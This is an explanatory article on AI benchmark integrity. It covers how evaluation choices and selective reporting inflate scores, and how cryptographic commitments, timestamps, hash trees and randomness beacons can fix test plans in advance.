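# Integrity of AI benchmarks: committing to tests in advance, managing versions and retiring tests

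## How does an AI benchmark work, and which choices can change its score?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that people use to compare AI models. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adds that a community of researchers has to adopt the test as a shared basis for comparison. Hundreds of benchmarks now exist, covering school mathematics, software repair and much else. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose one. Some scores also inform decisions about safety. As part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks from its models, OpenAI tracks how well those models do software work unaided.

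A score is the result of an experiment, and the people who run it make many choices that a single percentage cannot show. Some hardly matter, but others can move a model from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

### From a question to a published number

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark consists of 500 bookkeeping questions, called items. A group of accountants writes the items, each with one correct amount in euros, and sets a scoring rule that gives one point for the right amount and zero otherwise. Software called a harness processes the items one at a time. It wraps each item in a prompt ("Work through the problem and give the final amount on the last line"), sends it to the model with settings such as a maximum answer length, and saves the reply. It then searches the reply for the final amount and compares that with the accountants' answer. The model gets 400 items right, and its developer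 publishes a score of 80%.

When a benchmark tests an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, the harness gives the agent a computer to work on and scores the state the agent leaves it in. Another layer of software, often called a scaffold, supplies the tools and controls what the model sees at each step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that such a test measures the model and its scaffold together.

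The rule used to extract the final answer from a reply can greatly change the model's score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, then scored the same replies with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%, while a looser rule that looked for set phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

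In another experiment, Verma changed only the maximum length of the reply, counted in tokens (fragments of words). The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59% of the replies, but its score is more misleading than the 8-token score because 51.55% is a believable measure of a mediocre model's mathematical skill.

### Author, evaluator and developer

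A benchmark score involves three roles. The benchmark author writes the items and the scoring rule, the evaluator runs the harness and reports the result, and the model developer supplies the model. The US standards institute NIST is trying to separate these roles in a testing programme it launched in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit datasets that nobody else can see, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party.

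Elsewhere the roles often overlap. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to repair, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) links the release to the company's own risk tracking. OpenAI is therefore the author, evaluator and developer.

This happens for ordinary reasons. An author has to run some models to show that the test works, and so becomes an evaluator. A developer has its model before anyone else and wants scores on the day of release. Outsiders usually reach a model through a commercial hosting service, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, found that faults at these services were the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. Hard items are also expensive to write, and developers can pay for them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and had access to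 most of its problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

A party that holds two roles may have a stake in the score its choices affect. This doesn't prove cheating, but other parties rarely report scores to compare against. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

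### The parts of a specification

The specification is everything that determines a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, covers much of it in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). What the guide calls the "evaluation protocol" includes which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. A full specification also names the exact model and its settings, the number of attempts and, where a decision depends on the result, the pass threshold.

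Suppose a customer will buy the bookkeeping model only if it scores 85%. The model scores 80%, and the developer begins to reconsider the specification one part at a time.

| Part of the specification | Change after seeing the result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Drop 20 items as ambiguous; the model had failed 18 of them | 398 of 480, or 82.9% |
| Scoring rule | Accept amounts within 1% of the right one, which rescues 11 answers | 411 of 500, or 82.2% |
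| Prompt | Reword the instructions and run the test again | 409 of 500, or 81.8% |
| Attempts | Allow a second try at the 100 failed items; 24 come right | 424 of 500, or 84.8% |
| Model variant | Report a version that reasons for longer | 415 of 500, or 83.0% |
| Pass threshold | Persuade the customer to accept 80% | Still 80.0%, but now a pass |

Each change in the table can be defended, but the problem is making it after seeing the results. Ambiguous questions should be removed, and a bookkeeper who is one cent out because of rounding has not really failed. But a developer who looks for ambiguity only among the 100 failures will find it there, and will leave equally ambiguous items among the 400 successes. The changes also add up. If 2 of the 24 rescued items are among the 20 dropped ones, dropping items and allowing second tries together give 420 of 480, or 87.5%, so the model clears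 the original threshold without having improved.

Some adjustment of prompts and settings is necessary, since a badly worded prompt can hide what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to make these adjustments on one part of the test items, typically 70 to 80%, and take the final score from a part they have not looked at. Its guide lists failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

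### How far the same choices move real scores

Evaluators often leave out some of a benchmark's tasks, mostly for practical reasons. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI omits 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines; some need network access. Epoch expects this to have a negligible effect. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though Anthropic used all 500 for later models. For readers who cannot see which tasks are missing, the possible effect is larger. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks has solved about 358, so its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

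The evidence on prompts and answer formats is less clear. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 set-ups of the kind evaluators use. The set-ups differed in option order, prompt format and how the answer was read from the output. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up. That 58-point spread is larger than the 33-point gap between the best and worst of the 12 models under the standard set-up. Four models came first under at least one set-up, but two of them did so only once, by margins of one and three items.

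Scores varied much less when Epoch AI changed the prompts and sampling settings for gpt-oss, a reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ran from 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain on a test this small. This is compatible with Parupudi's results, because the largest effect there came from the choice between reading an answer the model writes out and picking the option to which it assigns the highest probability, and Epoch did not vary that choice. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Shah and Chaudhari, 2025) reports an effect somewhere between these two. Across six models and seven benchmarks, the choice among five prompting methods was enough to change leaderboards materially.

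The scaffold affects an agent's score more than the wording does. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Computing resources can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose by 6 percentage points from the tightest resource limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, but extra memory also let the agent use more resource-intensive methods that would otherwise have failed. Anthropic suggests distrusting leaderboard gaps of less than 3 percentage points until the configurations are known to match.

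The number of attempts can change a score the most, because it changes what the score measures. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in three independent tries, a measure called pass@3, is 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times is 42%. A developer could therefore report 98%, 75% or 42% for the same agent without making an arithmetic error.

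Meta entered a variant of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Meta had tuned this variant for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model the public received. A related practice, reporting only the best of many variants, is harder to detect.

Readers can seldom check these choices. In the *Evaluation Cards* collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the run. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% of results, though changing it raised the score of Verma's model from 0.08% to 93.18%.

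### Sampling error

Even with every choice settled in advance, 80% is an estimate. The 500 bookkeeping questions are a sample of all those the accountants might have written, and a different 500 would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for items that are either right or wrong. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of items, the standard error is

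√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

When two models both score around 80%, the gap between them has to reach about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, because the errors in the two scores combine. Comparing the models item by item can detect smaller gaps, because they tend to get the same items wrong. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of about 3.5 points is enough.

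The formula assumes that the items are independent. When many questions are about the same passage, they carry less information than the same number of independent questions. On one reading test, Miller found a true standard error three times as large as the simple estimate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the simple method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, which includes many agent benchmarks. Repeating each task only partly makes up for a small number of tasks. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, gives every model eight trials at each of 26 tasks, yet nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between the tasks.

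The interval's meaning also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the sampling error above applies to the wider population. In either case, the interval doesn't account for a developer choosing the specification after seeing the scores.

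### Contamination, saturation and versions

Contamination is a model's exposure to the items or their answers before or during the test. Many benchmarks are on the open web, and developers train models on text from the web, so answers can end up in the training data. An agent that is allowed to search the web may also find them during a task. A high score may then reflect recall rather than the skill the author meant to measure. One defence is a private test set, whose items the author withholds from the public and usually from model developers as well. NIST's programme relies on this, but outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes.

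A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent evaluator, had scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The gap between first and third is four of the 500 tasks, or 0.8 points, which is about the standard error of a score at that level. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

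Authors also correct and extend their tests, and each identified state of a benchmark is called a version. A new version can change much more than the test items. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, revised its task statements and the programs that check the answers. It also switched evaluation platforms and changed the harness or reasoning effort for four models. Its authors do not compare scores across the two versions.

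### Three separate properties

Someone deciding whether to trust a score needs to know whether the evaluator fixed the plan before seeing results, whether they ran the test they named, and whether that test still measures anything useful. Confirming one of these gives little evidence about the others.

The bookkeeping developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short fingerprint of the text, before the first run and then follow the plan exactly. If the plan covers 480 items and the press release gives only the benchmark's name, readers will still assume the score covers all 500. An evaluator can also run the right version in full, as planned, and learn very little. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends a different one. Running the old test carefully would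 not remove the contamination. Conversely, a new test that no model has seen may measure a real skill, but an evaluator can still spoil the result by trying six prompts and keeping the best.

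## How does a cryptographic hash fix a test plan in advance?

Suppose the bookkeeping developer shows its customer a test plan dated 1 March and a score dated 8 March. The developer typed both dates, so the customer cannot tell whether the plan came first. Publishing the plan on 1 March would prove that it did, but the plan may contain private test items or a pass threshold that the developer wants to keep from competitors. The developer can instead publish the plan's cryptographic hash, a short string, on 1 March and the plan itself later. The customer can then check that the two match.

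### The procedure

A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that most of the projects below use, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different string. The developer would use it as follows:

1. Write the whole specification, from the items to the pass threshold, into one file with a fixed format.
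2. Add a salt, which is a long random string.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the file.
4. Send the hash to an outside party for a timestamp, and publish both.
5. Run the test.
6. Release the file, with its salt, alongside the results.
7. Let anyone compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the published one.

The plan's format matters because the hash depends on the file's exact bytes. A threshold of "0.85" and one of "0.850" give different hashes, as do two copies of a plan that differ only in their line endings. This is harmless while the developer keeps the original file, but if software rebuilds the file from its contents, the hash can change even though the plan hasn't. A good format therefore allows only one way to write the same content. nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, a draft system for committing to benchmark items, fixes the order of the fields,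 forbids spaces between them and prescribes the text encoding.

Such rules are hard to get right. The developer of PRML, a format described below, wrote software for it in four programming languages and reports in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* that each new version exposed a different bug in the format's rules.

### Binding, hiding and the salt

Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment. A commitment is binding if its author cannot later produce a different text that matches it, so the customer can detect a change to the plan. It is hiding if nobody can learn the text from it before the author reveals it, so the developer can publish the hash without disclosing the plan early.

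The idea goes back to a puzzle in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981). Alice and Bob are divorced, live in different cities and want to flip a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice then flips, she can tell him he lost whatever the result. With a commitment, Alice first sends Bob a sealed choice of heads or tails, Bob guesses, and Alice opens it. The seal prevents Alice from changing her choice after hearing the guess and Bob from seeing it before he guesses.

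The bookkeeping developer would need to find two plans with the same hash to break the binding of a SHA-256 commitment, say one with a threshold of 85% and another with 80%. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are more possible files than hashes. But finding one by trial and error takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer can make.

Hiding is easier to get wrong. Suppose an author publishes the hash of the answer to a multiple-choice question, which is the single letter C. An outsider can hash A, B, C and D and see which result matches. If the secret is a threshold set at a whole percentage from 0 to 100, the outsider needs at most 101 guesses. Putting the threshold in a long file doesn't help if the outsider knows the rest of the file, because there are still only 101 versions to try.

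A salt makes guessing impractical. If the author hashes the letter together with a salt of 128 random bits, the outsider has to guess the salt as well as the letter. The author must keep the salt secret until the reveal and must not lose it, because nobody can open the commitment without it. Items to be revealed at different times need different salts. Otherwise, once the author publishes the salt with the first answer, an outsider could find each remaining answer in at most four guesses.

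### What a timestamp shows

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta looked for a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. They first considered a service that would keep a dated copy of every document, but it could read the documents, lose them or lie about the dates. Sending only a hash keeps the document private. The service also doesn't need to store anything if it adds the time to the hash, signs the result and returns it to the client.

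A dishonest service could still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore linked the certificates in a chain, each containing data from the one before it. To back-date a plan, the service would have to insert it into a chain whose later certificates other clients already hold. Haber and Stornetta admit that the service could also fake a long stretch of the chain, and Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme.

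The alternative scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines which other users must sign and date it, so the author cannot simply pick friends. If half of all users are willing to cheat and the scheme requires 20 signatures, an author would have to try about a million hashes to find one that selects only cheats.

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not when the test ran. The bookkeeping developer could run the test in February, write a plan to suit the result, have it timestamped on 1 March and announce the score a week later. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that showing something happened after a given moment requires it to contain information that nobody could have predicted before then. Some evaluators have found ways to build such information into a test.

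Bayer and colleagues also describe how to renew a timestamp when its cryptography weakens, which matters for a plan or test set that stays sealed for years. Before anyone breaks the old timestamp, the owner gets a new one, made with a stronger method, that must cover both the document and the old certificate. Renewing the certificate alone, as the 1991 paper proposed, would fail if someone could find a second document with the same hash. The 1992 paper gives MD4 as an example of a hash function that seemed reasonably secure, but a cryptographer published MD4 collisions within a few years.

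### PRML

PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, is a format for applying this procedure to one kind of claim, that a model will reach a certain score on a certain dataset. This description relies on documentation from PRML's developer, who runs a small Estonian company. A PRML file, or manifest, records the metric, the comparison (such as "at least"), the threshold, the random seed and the hash of the dataset. It does not record the prompt, the maximum reply length or the number of attempts, so an evaluator who wants to fix those has to commit to them separately.

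The software, falsify, rewrites the manifest in a standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash. A public registry can then add a timestamp under RFC 3161, an internet standard in which a timestamping authority signs the hash together with the time. The registry can also add an entry to Rekor, a public log. It normally publishes the whole manifest, but a sealed option publishes only the hash and its timestamps.

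After the run, the user enters the observed score and gets one of three verdicts. PASS means the manifest still matches its hash and the score meets the threshold. FAIL means the manifest matches but the score falls short, and TAMPERED means the manifest has changed. In the developer's example, the threshold is 0.85, the hash begins with 9cb2a71b and a score of 0.934 passes. If someone then lowers the threshold to 0.80, the hash changes to one beginning with 77559d46 and the verdict becomes TAMPERED, even though 0.934 exceeds both thresholds.

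This works only if the original hash is stored outside the manifest. Otherwise, according to the documentation for *PRML pre-registration integration for Giskard scenario results*, which connects PRML to a testing tool, the software takes the hash from the file it is checking and can return only PASS or FAIL.

The developer presents PRML only as proof that the criteria were set before the test was run. Whoever ran the test supplies the score, and the software cannot check whether it is true. Strictly, a PRML receipt shows only that the manifest existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It does not prove that the criteria came first, because the test could have been run before the timestamp, as the documentation for falsify acknowledges.

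One public example is an evaluation of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text. PRML's developer fixed and timestamped six pass thresholds on 11 October 2026, which the developer says was before the main run, and reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them. The developer's four implementations of PRML agree on a shared set of 21 test cases, but nobody else has written an implementation yet.

### Git, registries and independent timestamps

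Many researchers who hash their plans keep the evidence in git, a system for tracking changes to files. Git gives each saved state, called a commit, an identifier computed from its contents and from the commit before it, so the commits form a chain much like Haber and Stornetta's. A tag is a name attached to one commit.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tags each test plan and writes a SHA-256 hash into the plan's own header. Software recomputes the hash at every commit and blocks the commit if it doesn't match the header. Zhang corrects flaws in a new tagged version and keeps the old one, so readers can follow the corrections. This method protects well against careless edits but poorly against the repository's owner, who can change the text and the header together, set any commit date and rewrite the history. Outsiders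 would notice only if they already had an earlier copy.

The same limit applies to *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which keeps the plan's hash, its time and the tags that froze it in the project's own repository. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a study of a model that turns questions into database queries, describes its commit times as the authors' own records. Most of its plans precede their first results by three minutes to nearly three and a half hours. But the plan for one run and a set of predictions entered the repository in the same commit as their results, so git gives no evidence of which came first. The authors intend to use an external registry in future.

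Git can also supply some evidence that the run came after the commit. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), Bronder tested whether a model playing a text adventure would report honestly on its quest. Each run's log contains the identifier of the commit it used, which nobody could have known before the commit existed. One run started 18 seconds after Bronder committed its rules.

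Bronder argues that forging this order would mean fabricating hours of model output. An owner willing to lie could more easily edit the identifier in a finished log, so the evidence still depends on trusting whoever holds the logs. Bronder also discloses that the plan for the first series dates from the middle of its run, though before anyone had read the samples, and that another run included uncommitted changes. The next series will use a registry and cryptographic timestamps.

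A registry keeps the plan and its date outside the researchers' control. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried 14 existing models, then registered its protocol on AsPredicted, a website for study plans, on 25 March 2026, and applied it to six models that came out later. This is strong evidence that the plan came before the results, because those six models did not exist when it was registered. The drawback is that the researchers had to wait for new models.

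In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) used OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger copied on thousands of computers. For four steps of the study, the Bitcoin block came before the first results. For three others, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers must rely on Gracia's own logs for the order. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes on average, and the times recorded in blocks can be off by an hour or more. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore submit the hash well ahead and wait for the block before starting the run.

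Gracia's study also shows how a sealed plan can stop constraining a study partway through. A rule for finding uncorrected errors in a legal dataset failed its quality check, and Gracia changed it without sealing the new version. The main result for that dataset, that 95.5% of testable corrections were missing, depends on the changed rule. Gracia discloses this and every other deviation.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM...*, took the most thorough precautions. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. The plan also named one future output of the NIST Randomness Beacon, which publishes a random number every minute. Panossian then hashed that number together with the sealed plan, and used the result to assign two writing formats to slots in the experiment and to order the requests to the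 models. That sequence of requests could not have existed before the beacon published its number. Bayer and colleagues had called for this kind of evidence.

The experiment supported neither of Panossian's two hypotheses. The sealing also caused three runs to time out while the software checked stored timestamp files, and repeating them broke the study's rule of one attempt per run.

| Evidence of order | Who controls the date | Main weakness |
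|---|---|---|
| Date typed in the plan | The author | The author can type any date |
| Git commit or tag | The repository's owner | The owner can rewrite the history unless others hold copies |
| Registry entry | The registry | Readers have to trust its records, and its operator may be able to read the plan |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | A timestamping authority | The authority, or a thief with its key, could sign a false date |
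| Bitcoin block | The Bitcoin network | Confirmation takes time, and block times are approximate |

An evaluator who already uses git can get most of the benefit with little extra work by having the plan's SHA-256 hash timestamped elsewhere. The commit identifier is a poorer choice because many repositories still compute it with SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have produced collisions.

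### Keeping the hashed file unchanged

Once the hash is public, any edit to the file makes the check fail, even an edit made for a good reason. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) hashed 15 plans for *ContextEcho*, a benchmark of how coding assistants' manner drifts over long sessions. For anonymous peer review, they replaced the author line in six of the plans with a placeholder. The standard checking command then reported nine files as OK and six as FAILED, although all 15 originals match their hashes. A reviewer cannot tell from a failed check alone whether someone removed a name or rewrote a pass threshold.

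Ding and colleagues add that their hashes show only that the plans have not been changed. The evidence that each plan was written before the test is the date in its header, and two of the 15 plans are unsigned drafts.

*LuthorSQL* had a similar problem. A placeholder in one plan was filled in after the plan was hashed, so the hash now matches only the first version in the paper's repository. Panossian avoided this by leaving the hashed text unchanged, including three statements that later events had made false, and printing the corrections beside it.

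### Proving one item with a hash tree

The author can publish a plan after the test, but publishing a private test set would make it useless. A hash tree lets the author commit to the whole set with one hash and later reveal a single item.

For a set of four items with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the author joins *h*₁ and *h*₂ and hashes the result to get *h*₁₂. The author does the same with *h*₃ and *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, then with *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ to get the root. Only the root needs to be public. To prove that item 3 was in the set, the author reveals the item along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The checker computes *h*₃ from the item, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, then combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ and compares the result with the root. The author also has to specify which hash goes on the left at each step.

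Each doubling of the set adds one hash to the proof. For 1,024 items the proof takes ten further hashes, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which fit in 320 bytes. The 500 bookkeeping items would need at most nine. Bayer and colleagues proposed using such trees for timestamping. They credited Merkle, who used them in 1980 for directories of encryption keys. Many users could combine their hashes into one root and print it in a newspaper, which would make the hashes very difficult to back-date.

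Every item in the tree needs its own salt. The proof for item 3 exposes *h*₄, and if item 4 is a short answer without a salt, anyone can find it by guessing. A tree could also have prevented the failed checks on the *ContextEcho* plans. If the author line had been one item and the rest of the plan another, reviewers could have checked the plan without seeing the names.

### Random spot checks

A customer who cannot see the whole test set can still ask the author to open some of it. Suppose the author committed to the items before the test and secretly altered 5% of them afterwards. Each randomly chosen item has a 95% chance of being unaltered, so the probability that 60 checks find at least one altered item is

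1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. For the 500 bookkeeping items it is slightly higher, about 96%, because the customer never draws the same item twice. Small changes are much harder to catch. If the author altered only 1% of the items, 60 checks would find one with a probability of about 45%, and reaching 95% would take about 300. The customer also needs evidence of which items the harness used, because the commitment doesn't show that.

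The author must not choose which items to open, and if the customer chooses them, other readers may suspect that the two cooperated. A public randomness beacon such as NIST's solves this by publishing numbers that nobody can predict and everyone can look up later. A fixed rule then turns a number into a selection. In the randomised trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an independent statistician used the NIST beacon to assign participants to work with or without a language model, so that others could audit the assignment.

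nocherry's draft applies the idea to benchmarks, and one of its examples happens to be an author with 500 test cases. The author submits the hashes of all the items and the share to reveal. A server records the time and waits for the next number from drand, a public beacon that produces one every three seconds. A shuffle based on that number picks the items, 60 of them if the share is 12%. Anyone with the receipt and the revealed files can repeat the selection and check the hashes offline.

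A spot check can detect alterations made after the commitment only if the items to be checked are drawn after the test. Under the draft, the author learns the selection within seconds of committing and could then alter any of the other 440 items without being asked to open them. An early draw can still give outsiders a fair sample of the items' quality.

The draft is also wrong that including the current beacon number in each receipt limits back-dating to about three seconds. Old beacon numbers stay public, so a dishonest server could issue a receipt today with last month's number. Because the number is unpredictable, it proves that the receipt was issued after the number was published, but not how long after. Sending each commitment to several independent servers, as the draft also recommends, protects better against back-dating.

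An author can also commit repeatedly and keep only the most flattering receipt. If 25 of the 500 items have wrong answers, a draw of 60 misses all of them about 4% of the time, so an author would need about 27 attempts on average to get such a draw. At three seconds each, that takes less than two minutes. nocherry's receipts therefore include the number of commitments made with the same signing key in the past hour and month, though an author can avoid the count by creating new keys.

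## What does advance commitment prevent, and what does it miss?

A sealed plan stops its author from changing it later, but not from running many tests and publishing only one. Suppose the bookkeeping developer has 27 versions of its model, tests each one under the same sealed plan and announces only the highest score. The plan came before every run and its hash matches, but the announced score is probably too high.

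### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified the variants from about 5,800 of these contests, collected from the site between January and March. Meta had another 16 variants on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private variants in the same period.

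The platform gave developers the scores of their private variants and did not require them to publish any of those scores. A developer could therefore test many variants and release the one that scored best. Singh and colleagues could not see Meta's private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Most of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

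The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for an ordinary test. Suppose all 27 versions of the bookkeeping model have a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores on 500 items differ only by chance. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, as before. If the errors are independent, the highest of *n* scores exceeds the true accuracy by an average number of standard errors that *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives as roughly

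(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

For *n* = 27, this is 2.0 standard errors, or 3.6 points. On average, the developer would announce 83.6% for a model no better than the other 26.

The errors are not independent, because all the versions answer the same 500 items. If the test has many easy questions, every version scores too high, and choosing among them doesn't add to that shared error. Only the part of the error that differs between versions can affect which one scores highest. If the scores have a correlation of *r*, the gain from choosing the best version is multiplied by √(1 − *r*).

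Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in five versions of a small Qwen model. They averaged each version's scores on two tests, GSM8K and MMLU, whose 14,042 questions cover 57 subjects. The correlation was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as the random sample, and 0.92 when they treated MMLU's subjects as the sample instead. These two values give very different results for the bookkeeping test:

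| Versions tested | Gain with independent errors | Gain at correlation 0.46 | Gain at correlation 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 2.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |

Outsiders can't tell which column applies to a particular developer, because they can't see the losing versions or how many there were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have chosen among while its published lead remained statistically convincing. On an older leaderboard of open models, the first-placed model's lead would remain convincing if its developer had chosen among 17 versions with a correlation of at least 0.56, but not among 27. A stricter calculation reduces the 17 to eight. Of 394 leads over the next-ranked developer's model, 391 were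 too small to be statistically convincing even without any hidden versions.

### The platform's reply and its new rules

Singh and colleagues also tried the practice by entering two identical copies of one model on Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

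LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place but about 50 points from 20 in another, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena objects that the 100-point figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead on the leaderboard would win about 51.6% of the votes against the other model, compared with about 64% for a 100-point lead.

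LMArena adds that private testing helps developers find models that really are better, and that the bias disappears as people cast fresh votes after release. How fast it disappears depends on whether the old votes stay in the average. If they do, 2,000 fresh votes added to 3,000 old ones remove only about 40% of the bias.

LMArena has since changed its rules several times. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, labelled the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena replaced this label in September 2025 with "preliminary", which applied to any model tested anonymously before its release.

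The rules also respond to the Llama 4 Maverick case, where Meta entered a different model from the one it released. The platform said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers who want a score listed before the public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

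Unreleased models are still exempt. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test any number of variants, withdraw them during the test and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score and a strict limit, such as three variants at a time. Readers cannot tell from the "preliminary" label whether a developer tried two variants or 50.

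### Choices an evaluator gives up

Advance commitment works better against changes to the specification of a single test. In the first section, the bookkeeping developer turned a failing score into a pass by dropping 20 ambiguous items and allowing second attempts. Under a plan committed to in advance, the developer could still remove ambiguous items, but only by a rule written before it knew which items the model had failed. The rule might require two accountants who have not seen the model's answers to agree that an item is ambiguous. The plan would also set the pass threshold, the tolerance for rounding errors and the number of attempts.

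A plan should also say when the test ends. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models and checks for a statistically significant difference after each fifth of the items, planning to stop as soon as one appears. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across all five checks is about 14%. The evaluator can avoid this by committing in advance to run all the items before checking, or to use a stricter criterion at each check.

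Committing to choices in advance does not make them good. An evaluator can commit to a threshold so low that any model would pass. Readers can at least see that threshold and object to it. Without the commitment, they could not tell whether the evaluator had lowered it after the run.

### Many plans and missing runs

An evaluator can also seal many plans and reveal only the one that worked. If each of 14 plans has a 5% chance of producing an impressive result by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The hashes make this easier to hide because readers cannot tell that the 14 plans are variations on one test.

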